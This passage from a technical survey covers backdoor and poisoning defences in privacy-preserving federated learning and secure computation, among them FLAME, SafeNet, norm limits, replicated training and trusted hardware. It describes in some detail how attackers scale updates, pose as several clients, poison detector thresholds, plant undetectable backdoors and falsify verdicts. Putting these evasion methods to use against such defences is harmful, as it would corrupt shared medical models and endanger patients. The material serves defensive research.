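The table of all these products is called the Gram matrix. It determines the lengths of the updates and the angles between them, so a server can reconstruct how the updates are arranged relative to one another, but not their overall orientation.

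Suppose three hospitals have updates with only two parameters: A = (3, 4), B = (8, 6) and C = (−4, 3). The servers open the lengths 5, 10 and 5. They also open the distances, which are 0.04 between A and B, 1 between A and C, and 1.28 between B and C. The formula gives this Gram matrix:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 48 | 0 |
| B | 48 | 100 | −14 |
| C | 0 | −14 | 25 |

To draw the updates, a server can put A at (5, 0). B's first coordinate must then be 48 ÷ 5 = 9.6, and because B has length 10, its second coordinate is 2.8 or −2.8. If the server picks −2.8, the product of B and C puts C at (0, 5). The result is the true arrangement, turned by 53 degrees. Picking 2.8 gives its mirror image.

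Several papers treat this remaining uncertainty as sufficient protection. *A Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Approach for Kernel methods* (2023) argues that countless rotations of the data produce the same Gram matrix, so a party who sees only the matrix cannot recover the data. Its proof assumes that this party does not collude with anyone who supplied data. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* opens the distances between updates to one of two servers and calls the leak marginal for large networks. It notes that a distance does not show whether two updates differ slightly in every parameter or greatly in one. This protocol also reveals less than leaky FLAME, because the server cannot locate zero in the drawing without the lengths.

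Opening such values is common in this field. In *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020), the users compute pairwise distances on their shares and send the results to the server, which looks for outliers. The server in *ByzSecAgg* (2023) recovers all the pairwise distances too. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025), Qin, Yang and Tang let one server learn each update's length and its cosine similarity to a single reference vector. With 50 clients, that server learns 100 numbers per round, compared with 1,275 in leaky FLAME, and it doesn't directly learn how similar any two clients are.

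### What a server can infer

A server can learn something about the hospitals even if it never recovers a parameter. Clients with similar data tend to produce updates that point in similar directions, and Yordanov cites work by Sattler and others that groups clients by their data using cosine similarity alone. If one of the twenty hospitals is known to treat only children, an update close to its update suggests that the hospital that sent it also treats many children. Lengths are less specific, but an unusually long update can indicate unusual data. A server that records these values over many rounds can build a profile of each hospital. Early rounds reveal the most because the updates are larger then and depend more on which diagnoses the data contain.

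Collusion makes the leak much worse. Suppose a server colludes with hospital A and knows that A's update is (3, 4). The part of B's update along A's is 48/25 · (3, 4), or (5.76, 7.68). The rest has length 2.8 and is perpendicular to A's update, so B's update is either (8, 6) or (3.52, 9.36). If the server also knows C's update, only (8, 6) fits.

*An Attacker's View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (Liu, Giannella and Kargupta, 2006) analyses the general case. An attacker who knows as many independent vectors as there are dimensions can recover all the others exactly. With fewer known vectors, the attacker recovers only the part of each unknown vector that is a combination of the known ones, plus the length of the remaining part. The attacker can use these lengths to work out whose data they can guess best.

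A real model has far more parameters than there are hospitals, so colluding hospitals can never reveal everything this way in a single round. But when two hospitals have similar updates, knowing one is enough to estimate the other well. At a cosine distance of 0.04, estimating B by the part that points along A gives an error of 28% of B's length, whether the model has two parameters or 100,000. At a distance of 0.8, the error is 98%, so the estimate is almost worthless.

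The colluding hospital can also choose its update to learn something specific. If it trains only on images from one type of scanner, the distances may show which other hospitals use that type. An update with a single non-zero parameter would reveal the value of that parameter in every other hospital's update.

Similar data can partly replace a colluding hospital. In a second attack, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has other samples from the same source as the hidden data, and find the rotation by matching the directions in which each set varies most. With 50 samples, they recovered 1,000 hidden two-dimensional points almost exactly. The abstract of *Known sample attacks on relation preserving data transformations* reports that 4 to 10 known records are enough to retrieve unknown ones with more than 95% precision, using only the relative order of distances. Adding noise reduced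 the precision by only 10%.

These attacks targeted ordinary data records. Liu and colleagues' second attack tries 2ⁿ combinations for n dimensions, and they tested its running time only up to 12 dimensions, so it does not directly apply to 50 updates with 100,000 parameters. Profiling and collusion are more realistic dangers for the hospitals. Yordanov considers the leaky version acceptable only if the hospitals tolerate the leak and can rule out collusion between servers and clients.

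### The verdict is a leak too

Opening only the verdicts still reveals something about the hospitals' private data. FLAME rejects updates that differ from most others, so a rejection shows that a hospital has unusual patients or has cheated. One verdict reveals at most one bit, but with 20 hospitals and 100 rounds, the servers open 2,000 verdicts, and a hospital that FLAME rejects in 90 of the 100 rounds stands out clearly.

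Verdicts also help attackers adapt. A malicious client can use them to learn how much of its data it can poison without being rejected. If this limit stayed the same, the client could find it to within one percentage point in seven rounds by halving the remaining range each time. The limit actually moves because it depends on the other clients' updates, but an attacker with several clients can test several amounts in one round. *ByzSecAgg* makes this easy by sending the list of accepted users to everyone.

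The servers can avoid this by applying the verdicts without opening them, as in the oblivious filters described earlier. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* instead divides the knowledge between its two servers. One server sees the distances and decides how much weight each update gets, but never sees the combined update. It splits the weights into shares, so the other server can compute the combined update without learning whose contributions went into it. Clients receive only the new model. An attacker can still test whether its backdoor works in that model, but it learns less from this than from a list of verdicts, especially if it controls several clients.

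Some verdicts can't be hidden from the people they affect. If the hospitals reject a finished model, everyone will notice that they aren't using it. If STRIP rejects a scan, the clinic that submitted it has to learn that it won't get a diagnosis. The servers could return a random diagnosis to hide the rejection from an attacker, but that would endanger patients whose scans were rejected by mistake.

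When the parties have to open verdicts, they can limit how many they open and when. With 20 hospitals, if the servers open only the number of rejected clients, they reveal at most 4.4 bits per round, instead of up to 20 bits from individual verdicts. Opening the individual verdicts only after training would prevent attackers from using them in the same training run. A service that answers queries can limit the queries per client, which also limits how many verdicts an attacker can collect.

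### Adding noise to the verdict

Differential privacy can limit what the verdicts reveal, at the price of some wrong ones. The simplest method is to flip each verdict with a certain probability before opening it, using a random bit that no server knows. If that probability is

1 ÷ (1 + e^ε)

then no change to the inputs can make either verdict more than e^ε times as likely. With ε = 5, 0.7% of the verdicts are wrong, and with ε = 1, 27% are. In the simplest form of accounting, the values of ε add up. To stay within a total of 10 over 100 rounds, the hospitals could use only 0.1 per verdict, and then almost 48% of the verdicts would be wrong, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

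Flipping the verdict protects a hospital's entire dataset. If the hospitals only want to protect individual patients, much less noise can be enough. Suppose STRIP checks 1,000 scans from one hospital, and the servers reject the hospital if more than 50 look suspicious. One scan changes this count by at most 1, so the servers can add a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε before the comparison. With ε = 1, the noise exceeds 5 in either direction less than 1% of the time, so it rarely changes the verdict for a hospital with 20 or 200 suspicious scans. This doesn't work as well for activation clustering, where a single scan can move a cluster's centre and change the result for many others. Yordanov notes that sampling the noise with ordinary floating-point numbers can break the privacy guarantee, so the sampler needs careful programming.

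Clients could instead add noise to their own updates before sending them, so that the servers could open everything and run any detector in the clear. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* warns that deep learning is generally hard under this stricter form of privacy, and FLAME's formula shows why. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of at least 4.8 times the clipping bound. Over 100,000 parameters, the noise is about 1,500 times as long as the longest update that clipping allows. The noisy updates would point in practically random directions, and FLAME could not tell them apart.

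### False alarms that nobody can check

Most rejections can be mistakes even if the detector works well. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP rejects about 100 of 10,000 clean scans. If another five scans contain a trigger and STRIP catches them all, about 95% of the rejected scans are clean. If the scans are not encrypted or secret-shared, a radiologist could look at the 105 rejected scans and release the clean ones.

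When the training data is hidden, the servers can return each result only to the hospital that supplied the scan, which can already read that scan. An honest hospital could then check the scan for a square in the corner or a wrong label, but a malicious one would learn which of its poisoned scans had passed. If it claimed that a rejected scan was a false alarm, the other hospitals couldn't verify this without seeing the scan.

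The rejection of a whole update is harder to contest because it depends partly on the other hospitals' updates. In the Reddit test of FLAME, more than three quarters of the rejected models were honest. A hospital with unusual patients might be excluded round after round without knowing it, while the model gets worse for those patients. The hospital can at least test each new model on its own records. Poor accuracy would give it a reason to ask for a review, though it would not prove that the servers had excluded it. The hospitals should agree before training who may open what in such a review, since any of them might later have a reason to refuse.

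### Can a server falsify the verdict?

All of this assumes that the verdict is correct. In a semi-honest protocol with two servers, the servers may each hold one bit of the verdict, with an XOR of 1 meaning "reject". A server that flips its bit before the opening turns a rejection into an acceptance, and the other server cannot detect the change. Some designers accept this risk because a company that cheats could be caught and lose its reputation. But Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues found in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) that a party who deviates from such a protocol can corrupt training or expose private data with almost no risk of detection.

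Protocols with malicious security prevent this with the secret tags α·x described in the first section, also called message authentication codes. In arithmetic modulo a power of two, a simple tag is not enough. For example, modulo 256, x = 7 and α = 6 give the tag 42. If a server adds 128 to x, the new value is 135, but the old tag still fits because 6·135 = 810, which is also 42 modulo 256. This works for every even α, so the change goes undetected half the time.

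SPDZ2k, the protocol that Yordanov uses, solves the problem by adding extra bits to the numbers. With eight extra bits, the servers calculate modulo 65,536 but use only the lowest eight bits as the value. Adding 128 to x now changes the correct tag by 768, so the old tag no longer matches. If α is a random number from 0 to 255, the change is different for every α, and the server has only a 1 in 256 chance of guessing it. Yordanov uses 64 extra bits, which makes the chance negligible. SPDZ2k needs roughly twice as much communication as SPDZ, the original protocol, which works modulo a prime and doesn't need the extra bits.

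In 2020 measurements by Escudero and colleagues, malicious security made secret comparisons about 63 times slower than semi-honest security with two servers and about nine times slower with three. The extra time may be worth it for a detector that runs once on a finished model, because a single false verdict would put the backdoored model into use.

Tags also can't force a server to finish the protocol. When two servers open the verdict, one may receive the other's share first, see "reject", and stop before sending its own. The hospitals should therefore treat an interrupted check as a failed one and not use the model until a check has finished. A corrupt server could then block a clean model by stopping early, but it could not get a backdoored one accepted.

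### What authentication does not cover

A security proof covers only the protocol, so the hospitals also need to test the code that implements it. In *Is MPC Secure?*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2025) used neural networks to look for data leaks in 29 commonly used implementations from CrypTen, TF-Encrypted and MP-SPDZ. They found leaks in 12, some serious enough to let someone reconstruct the original data. Yordanov's program is also built on MP-SPDZ, but it doesn't necessarily have one of these flaws.

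Authentication also does not detect poisoned inputs, because a poisoned scan gets valid tags like any other. This includes poisoned scans among the clean examples that a detector needs. Suppose each of the twenty hospitals supplies 100 supposedly clean scans, and the servers set STRIP's threshold at the 20th smallest of the 2,000 entropies. If a malicious hospital puts its trigger on all 100 of its scans, these will probably have the lowest entropies. The threshold then falls to the 20th smallest entropy among the triggered scans, so about 80% of later scans with the trigger will pass, even though every tag is valid and the servers computed the threshold correctly.

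A provider could also submit a clean model to the detector and then use a backdoored one to answer patients' queries. If the servers keep the checked model in authenticated shares and use those shares for every query, the authentication tags prevent this swap. If the provider runs the model itself, it needs to prove that it is using the model that passed.

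## What can replace inspection when the data stay hidden?

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. A provider can use one to show that it is running the model that passed inspection. In federated learning, these proofs can replace part of the inspection. A hospital proves that its update is too small to do much harm in a single round, instead of having servers search the update for a backdoor.

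### Limits on the size of an update

A server that averages 20 updates reduces each one's influence to a twentieth, so attackers multiply their update by a large factor to compensate. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) tested this attack in *RoFL*. One malicious client among 30 multiplied its update by 30, and after one round a digit classifier classified 7s as 1s. In a test with photographs, one client among 40 used a factor of 100 to make the model classify green cars as birds. The attack failed once the server limited the length of updates to 4.0 in the digit test and 5.0 in the photograph test, even when the attacker used one of three strategies designed for such limits.

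Checking the length of an update takes much less work than comparing updates with one another. The servers add up the squares of all its parameters and compare the sum with the square of the limit, so they need one square per parameter and one comparison per client. To square a secret x, they prepare shares of a random a and of a², open d = x − a, and compute

x² = d² + 2·d·a + a²

They open only one number, while an ordinary multiplication opens two. In Yordanov's measurements, computing the lengths took a small fraction of the time needed for the cosine distances.

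The sum of squares can overflow, though. Modulo 256, the update (16, 0) has a squared length of 256, which becomes 0 and satisfies any limit. The servers also have to check that each parameter lies in a small range. If both parameters are between −8 and 7, the sum is at most 128 and can't wrap around. These checks make up a large part of the work because every parameter needs one, but they can run in parallel.

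*RoFL* needs only one server, because the clients prove that their parameters are in range. Each client first sends a commitment to every parameter x, which fixes the value without revealing it:

C = gˣ·hʳ

Here g and h are public and r is a random secret. For example, let g = 2 and h = 3, with arithmetic modulo 23. One hospital commits to 3 with r = 5 and sends 2³·3⁵, which is 12. Another commits to 4 with r = 2 and sends 2⁴·3², which is 6. The product of the two commitments is 72, or 3 modulo 23. This is also the commitment to 3 + 4 = 7 with r = 5 + 2 = 7. The server already learns the sum of the updates from secure aggregation, so it can check that the hospitals submitted the numbers they had committed to. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find a second value that fits the same commitment.

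The clients then prove statements about the committed values with Bulletproofs, a type of zero-knowledge proof. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), the proof's length grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, while the time to create and check it grows in direct proportion to that number. Going from 100,000 parameters to the 11 million of ResNet-18 makes the proof less than 50% longer, but creating and checking it takes 110 times as long. The clients must also send 110 times as many commitments.

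*EIFFeL* (2021) supports any check on an update that the parties can write as a formula, not just limits on its size. Clients split their updates using secret sharing and attach proofs that the other parties check on the shares. With 100 clients and 10% poisoning, it trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as training without poisoning, at 2.4 seconds per iteration. The clients need secure channels to one another and must take part in several rounds of the protocol, which is easier for twenty hospitals than for thousands of phones.

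Two servers that don't collude can avoid most of this cryptography. In Elsa, the clients supply the Beaver triples and similar random numbers, which speeds up the online phase. According to *AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025), Elsa keeps the updates private when a server is malicious but doesn't ensure that the result is correct. *AlphaFL* adds this guarantee. If no server colludes with a client, it takes 25% to 79% longer than Elsa but sends less data. Its servers calculate a new limit from the clients' updates in every round and apply it without revealing the limit or the results of the checks, so a malicious client can't use these to adapt its attack.

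### Why small updates can still plant a backdoor

A limit on an update's length doesn't restrict its direction. If the limit is 5, the perpendicular updates (3, 4) and (4, −3) both pass. When the server averages 20 updates, a malicious client can shift the model by at most 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 per round. Over 100 rounds, these shifts could add up to 25.

Honest clients can keep these small steps from adding up. Many of them have pictures of cars, so their updates correct a model that starts to mistake green cars for birds. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests without a limit, an attacker who took part in every round kept this backdoor working more than 80% of the time. A limit of 5.0 prevented this and hardly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

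The limit worked much less well for rare inputs, such as 7s written in the European style or planes of one airline. Few honest clients have such images, so few updates correct the error. Jiang and colleagues also note that an attacker can keep influencing the model on rare inputs by periodically weakening the attack. A white square in the corner of a scan is probably an extreme case, because no honest hospital has scans with that square.

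The limit also applies to each client separately, so an attacker who registers as five clients can move the model five times as far. This is a serious problem for open systems, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* develops attacks of this kind. Hospitals that know one another can prevent it more easily.

Some proofs protect the clients from the server but don't stop poisoned updates. In Liao, Li and Wang's *EIFL* (2026), the clients check that the server has added their models correctly. They derive a random vector from a hash of the server's result, and each client shares the inner product of this vector with its own model. If two clients have (3, 4) and (4, −3) and the vector is (2, 5), the inner products are 26 and −7. The correct sum of the models, (7, 1), gives 19, which matches the sum of the inner products. With the same vector, a false sum of (7, 2) would give 24. The server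 can't prepare a false result that fits the vector, because changing the result also changes the vector. But the check would also succeed if (4, −3) contained a backdoor. Liao and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol and treat malicious updates as a separate problem.

### One vote per hospital

While all the defences so far try to protect a single joint model, *SafeNet*, by Chaudhari and colleagues, combines separately trained models. Each hospital trains its own model on its own unencrypted data, holding back 10% of the data for testing. It then secret-shares the model and the test data with the servers. The servers run each model on all the hospitals' test data and exclude models with low accuracy. They then run the remaining models on each query and return the most common answer.

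A backdoored model will normally pass the accuracy test, because it classifies ordinary scans accurately. But it has only one vote, so if one of twenty hospitals has planted a backdoor, a scan with the trigger gets one false vote for "healthy", and the trigger doesn't affect the other nineteen models.

The votes also show how many malicious hospitals it would take to change an answer. If the winning answer has c₁ votes and the runner-up has c₂, the answer stays the same as long as the number of malicious hospitals is at most

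t = ⌈(c₁ − c₂)/2⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose 14 models vote "pneumonia", 4 vote "healthy" and 2 vote for other diseases. The margin is 10, so t is 4. Four hospitals that switch from "pneumonia" to "healthy" change the result to 10 against 8, while five would produce a tie at 9. If the vote is 11 to 9, t is 0, and a single hospital could turn it into a tie.

This guarantee holds for any backdoor, including ones that no detector could find. It doesn't mean that the answer is correct. For that, Chaudhari and colleagues assume that each honest model is wrong with a probability of at most p and that the models' errors are independent. With m hospitals, t of them malicious, the expected number of correct votes is at least (m − t)·(1 − p). Setting this to at least half of all votes gives

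t ≤ m·(1 − 2p) ÷ (2·(1 − p))

For 20 hospitals with an error rate of 20%, the limit is 7.5, so the vote can tolerate seven malicious hospitals. With an error rate of 40%, it can tolerate only three. Assuming that errors are independent is a strong assumption, since a scan that is difficult for one hospital's model is probably difficult for the others too.

In tests with a classifier that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7, the backdoor never worked when up to 9 of 20 data owners were poisoned. Under joint training, one poisoned owner had been enough for it to work. The vote protected less well against attacks on particular images that were already hard for the models to classify. With one poisoned owner out of ten, such an attack on pictures of clothing succeeded 32% of the time.

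SafeNet also saves a lot of time because training, the slowest part, happens outside the protocol. The following figures are for a network with three hidden layers that ten data owners trained on the pictures of clothing. The four servers ran a protocol with malicious security over a fast local network.

| | Joint training under MPC, 10 epochs | SafeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3.9 hours | 5.9 minutes |
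| Training traffic | 2,803 GB | 76 GB |
| Accuracy on clean images | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| Backdoor success, one poisoned owner | 100% | 0% |

SafeNet was 39 times faster than joint training and sent 36 times less data. The speedup depends on how many epochs (passes through the training data) the joint training needs. With one epoch, SafeNet would be only about four times faster. These times exclude the training each owner does on its own computers.

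Predictions become slower because the servers must run every model for every query. Chaudhari and colleagues measured 26 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 3.5 milliseconds for a single model. If all the owners start from the same public model and retrain only its last layer, the servers can run the shared layers once, and a prediction takes 1.62 times as long as with a single model. But a backdoor in the public model would then affect every vote.

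The main disadvantage is that no model learns from the combined data, which is often the reason for working together. If only two of the twenty hospitals have treated a certain disease, the other eighteen will outvote them. SafeNet's accuracy fell as the owners' data became less alike. On CIFAR-10, it reached 62.8%, compared with 65% for a model trained on all the data. SafeNet classified at least 51.9% of the test images correctly no matter what one malicious owner did, and at least 39.8% with two malicious owners.

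Training each model on data from several hospitals would make the individual votes more accurate but let attackers influence more of them. If 20 hospitals train one model for every possible pair, a malicious hospital influences 19 of the 190 models, or 10% instead of 5%. With groups of four, it influences 20%. Chaudhari and colleagues compared SafeNet with an earlier defence of this type on handwriting from 100 people, and SafeNet could guarantee more correct answers.

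Rose and colleagues' UTrace instead lets data owners keep a jointly trained model and look for the owner responsible if it misbehaves. This preserves the benefits of combining the data, but it helps only after someone has noticed an attack.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for certain training algorithms, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even when the weights and training data are visible. Detection can therefore fail even without encryption.

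Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, therefore try to remove backdoors without looking for them. They start from a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 256 but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5 reliably, a user picks a random number, such as 100, and has the program compute 7 + 100 and 5 − 100, which gives 107 and 161. The user then has the program add those two answers, which gives 12. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common result will almost certainly be right.

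The same idea can bypass a trigger. Suppose a risk score should be 2a + 3b for two measurements a and b, but a backdoored model returns 0 for the input (7, 5). A clinic can split this input into two random parts, such as (2, 1) and (5, 4), and submit those instead. The model returns 7 and 22, which add up to the correct score of 29. Because the attacker can't predict the parts, the model would have to give false answers for many ordinary inputs to corrupt the result, and it would then fail an accuracy test. The published method chooses parts that each look like an ordinary input and combines the results of many splits.

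Adding a little random noise to the input would be simpler but less secure, because the noisy versions all lie close to the original, and an attacker can train the model to give the false answer on all of them.

The method doesn't require the clinic to see the model's weights, so it could work with encrypted queries to a hidden model. Each split takes two predictions, and the user adds the results. Goldwasser and colleagues give proofs rather than measured running times, so the practical overhead is unknown.

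Their proofs assume that the true answers have a certain form. The method for single inputs requires the true answers to be close to a linear function or a polynomial of the input. A second method produces a complete clean model, but requires the true answers to be close to a "Fourier-heavy" Boolean function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few of the inputs. An attacker can't violate these assumptions by manipulating the model, because they concern the task and not the model.

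Nobody knows such a formula for medical scans, so a clinic that splits a scan into two random images has no known way to combine their diagnoses into a diagnosis of the original. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work for real models. They also prove that no method can be secure for every possible task, so some assumption about the true answers is always necessary.

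### Repeating the training

If the attacker is the company that trains the model, a customer can have several companies do the same work and compare the results. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) divides the training into short segments, all of which one cloud provider carries out. The customer also sends the starting model and data for randomly chosen segments to other providers. Honest providers should return similar models, because only random effects such as the order of the training images differ. A provider that also trains a backdoor should return a noticeably different model.

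To compare two models, the customer masks parts of some reference images and records how each model's predictions change. Comparing the weights directly is less reliable because an attacker can train a backdoored model whose weights stay close to those of a clean one. Defences that compare clients' weights using cosine distance, such as FLAME, may have the same weakness.

In the main test, eight of the 16 providers were malicious, each using a different backdoor. The 16 models form 120 pairs, 28 of which contain two honest models. The method looks for 28 distances between models that are unusually similar, then tests whether a provider's distances to the others fit with these. It identified 99.6% of the malicious providers. By contrast, Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models when the attacker trained the backdoor at a hundredth of the normal learning rate.

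The customer can save money by checking fewer segments. If the customer checks m segments of k steps each, out of T steps in total, the probability of checking any particular step is m·k ÷ T. With n providers, checking adds m·k·(n − 1) training steps. In the test, training took 45 segments of 2,000 steps. Checking nine of them with three providers would add 36,000 steps, or 40% of the original work, and would have a 20% chance of catching an attacker who manipulates a single step. Checking all 45 segments would triple the work. Planting a lasting backdoor usually takes more than one step, which makes detection more likely.

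The method doesn't help if the backdoor comes from the training data. If one hospital has doctored its scans, all the providers train on them and return similar models. Providers that collude to plant the same backdoor could also pass. Every provider can also read the data. To keep the scans hidden, the hospitals would have to run each repetition under MPC, preferably with a different set of servers. A protocol with malicious security already prevents a server from changing the computation, so repeating it would gain them little.

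Repeating the training or proving that it was done correctly is not enough to rule out a backdoor if the trainer chooses the random numbers. A trainer can plant the undetectable backdoors mentioned earlier by manipulating only the randomness, while using the right data and algorithm. The customer can supply the random numbers instead, or several servers can generate them together if at least one server is honest. In Jia and colleagues' method, the customer can choose the initial weights.

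### Inspecting the data inside a chip

Trusted hardware can run an ordinary detector on readable data while hiding the data from the server's operator. The processor reserves a protected area, called an enclave, that the server's other software can't access. Before sending anything, each hospital asks the hardware for a signed hash of the program in the enclave and compares it with the hash of the program the hospitals agreed on, a step called remote attestation. The hospital then encrypts its update with a key shared only with the enclave.

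Li, Rieger and colleagues (2023), in *FLAIRS*, ran FLAME this way on a reconfigurable chip, or FPGA. They give these times for one round of filtering, clipping and averaging:

| Models | FLAME under MPC | FLAIRS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CIFAR-10 models | 135 s | 0.26 s |
| 50 CIFAR-10 models | 766 s | 1.5 s |
| 100 models for household device traffic | 877 s | 3.0 s |

For the 50 CIFAR-10 models, FLAME without protection took 2.6 seconds. FLAIRS was faster because the FPGA performs many calculations at the same time. Computing the cosine distances still takes about four fifths of FLAIRS's running time.

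The detector doesn't have to change much either. The enclave can run HDBSCAN itself, leaving out only the features FLAME never uses, and it needs no special protocols for sorting, branches or loops. Li and colleagues expect that other defences could run on the same hardware, though a larger detector might not fit on one chip.

With an enclave, the hospitals no longer need two servers that don't collude. The enclave is designed to withstand an operator who controls all the other software on the server and deviates from the protocol. Instead, the hospitals have to trust the manufacturer to make a chip that protects the data and signs the hash correctly. They also have to trust anyone with physical access to the hardware, which in a data centre includes the operator's staff. Li and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis. Someone who breaks into the enclave can read every update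 in plaintext, whereas someone who breaks into one of two MPC servers gets only random shares.

FLAIRS doesn't make FLAME better at recognising backdoors, so FLAME's own weaknesses remain.

### Checking that nobody has changed the model

GuardianMPC, by Hashemi and colleagues, is meant to stop a provider from changing a model's weights or architecture, for example by adding a hidden part that responds to a trigger. It doesn't look for backdoors.

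The protocol uses garbled circuits and cut-and-choose. The provider prepares more garbled components than the computation needs, then opens a random selection chosen by the user. If one of ten components is wrong and the user has five opened, the user has a 50% chance of catching it. Real protocols use many more components and combine the unopened ones so that the chance of an undetected error is about 2⁻⁴⁰. The provider also has to commit to its inputs, including the weights, so it can't use one set of weights for the check and another for the prediction.

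GuardianMPC also hides the architecture by translating the network into instructions for a simple processor and garbling both the processor and the instructions. Someone who handles the garbled model can't read it, so they can't make a targeted change. This would stop a provider from passing a detector with a clean model and then answering queries with a backdoored one, provided that the commitment from the check also applies to the queries.

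These checks compare the model with what the provider committed to. If the provider inserts a backdoor before committing, every component is still correct and every input is still consistent, so the model passes. The checks therefore protect against tampering with a finished model only if an honest party garbles or commits to the original version first.

GuardianMPC also doesn't catch poisoned training data. It can train a model privately, and its checks make it hard for the provider to alter the weights during training, but they don't examine the data. Hashemi and colleagues explicitly exclude data poisoning from the scope of their work.

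The GuardianMPC paper measured running time on small networks, over a local connection with a latency of 0.2 milliseconds. The online phase of training a digit classifier for 15 epochs took 875 seconds, compared with 4,240 for SecureML, an older system with only semi-honest security. But GuardianMPC's preparation took longer, so its total time was about 1.25 times that of SecureML. For predictions with LeNet-5, another small digit classifier, the online phase took 21 times as long as an unprotected version on the same type of chip. The trained model was as accurate as one trained in plaintext, because GuardianMPC uses ordinary floating-point numbers and doesn't approximate the activation functions.

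The table compares the six approaches. For the norm limits, it gives the figures for *EIFFeL* and *AlphaFL*, because they come from complete systems.

| Approach | What stays hidden | Who must be trusted | Cost | Remaining attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on update size | Individual updates | Enough honest clients; with two servers, at least one of them | 2.4 s per iteration for 100 clients (*EIFFeL*); 25–79% more time than Elsa (*AlphaFL*) | Small harmful updates over many rounds, especially for rare inputs; one attacker posing as many clients |
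| SafeNet | Data and all models | The MPC servers, within the limits of the protocol; a clear majority of data owners | Training 39 times faster than joint training; predictions about 7 times slower | Inputs with a close vote; a backdoor in a shared public model |
| Removal without detection | Weights; queries too, if encrypted | Nobody, but the true answers must follow a suitable formula | Several predictions per query; no measured times | Any backdoor in a task without such a formula, such as diagnosing scans |
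| Repeated training | Nothing from the cloud providers | Enough honest providers; no collusion | 40% more training to check a fifth of the steps with three providers | Poisoned training data; changes in unchecked segments |
| FLAIRS | Updates, outside the chip | The chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access | 1.5 s for 50 models, compared with 766 s under MPC | Physical attacks; backdoors that FLAME misses |
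| GuardianMPC | Inputs, weights and, for predictions, the architecture | Whoever supplied the training data or the original model | 875 s online to train a small digit classifier, plus long preparation | Poisoned training data; backdoors inserted before the commitment |
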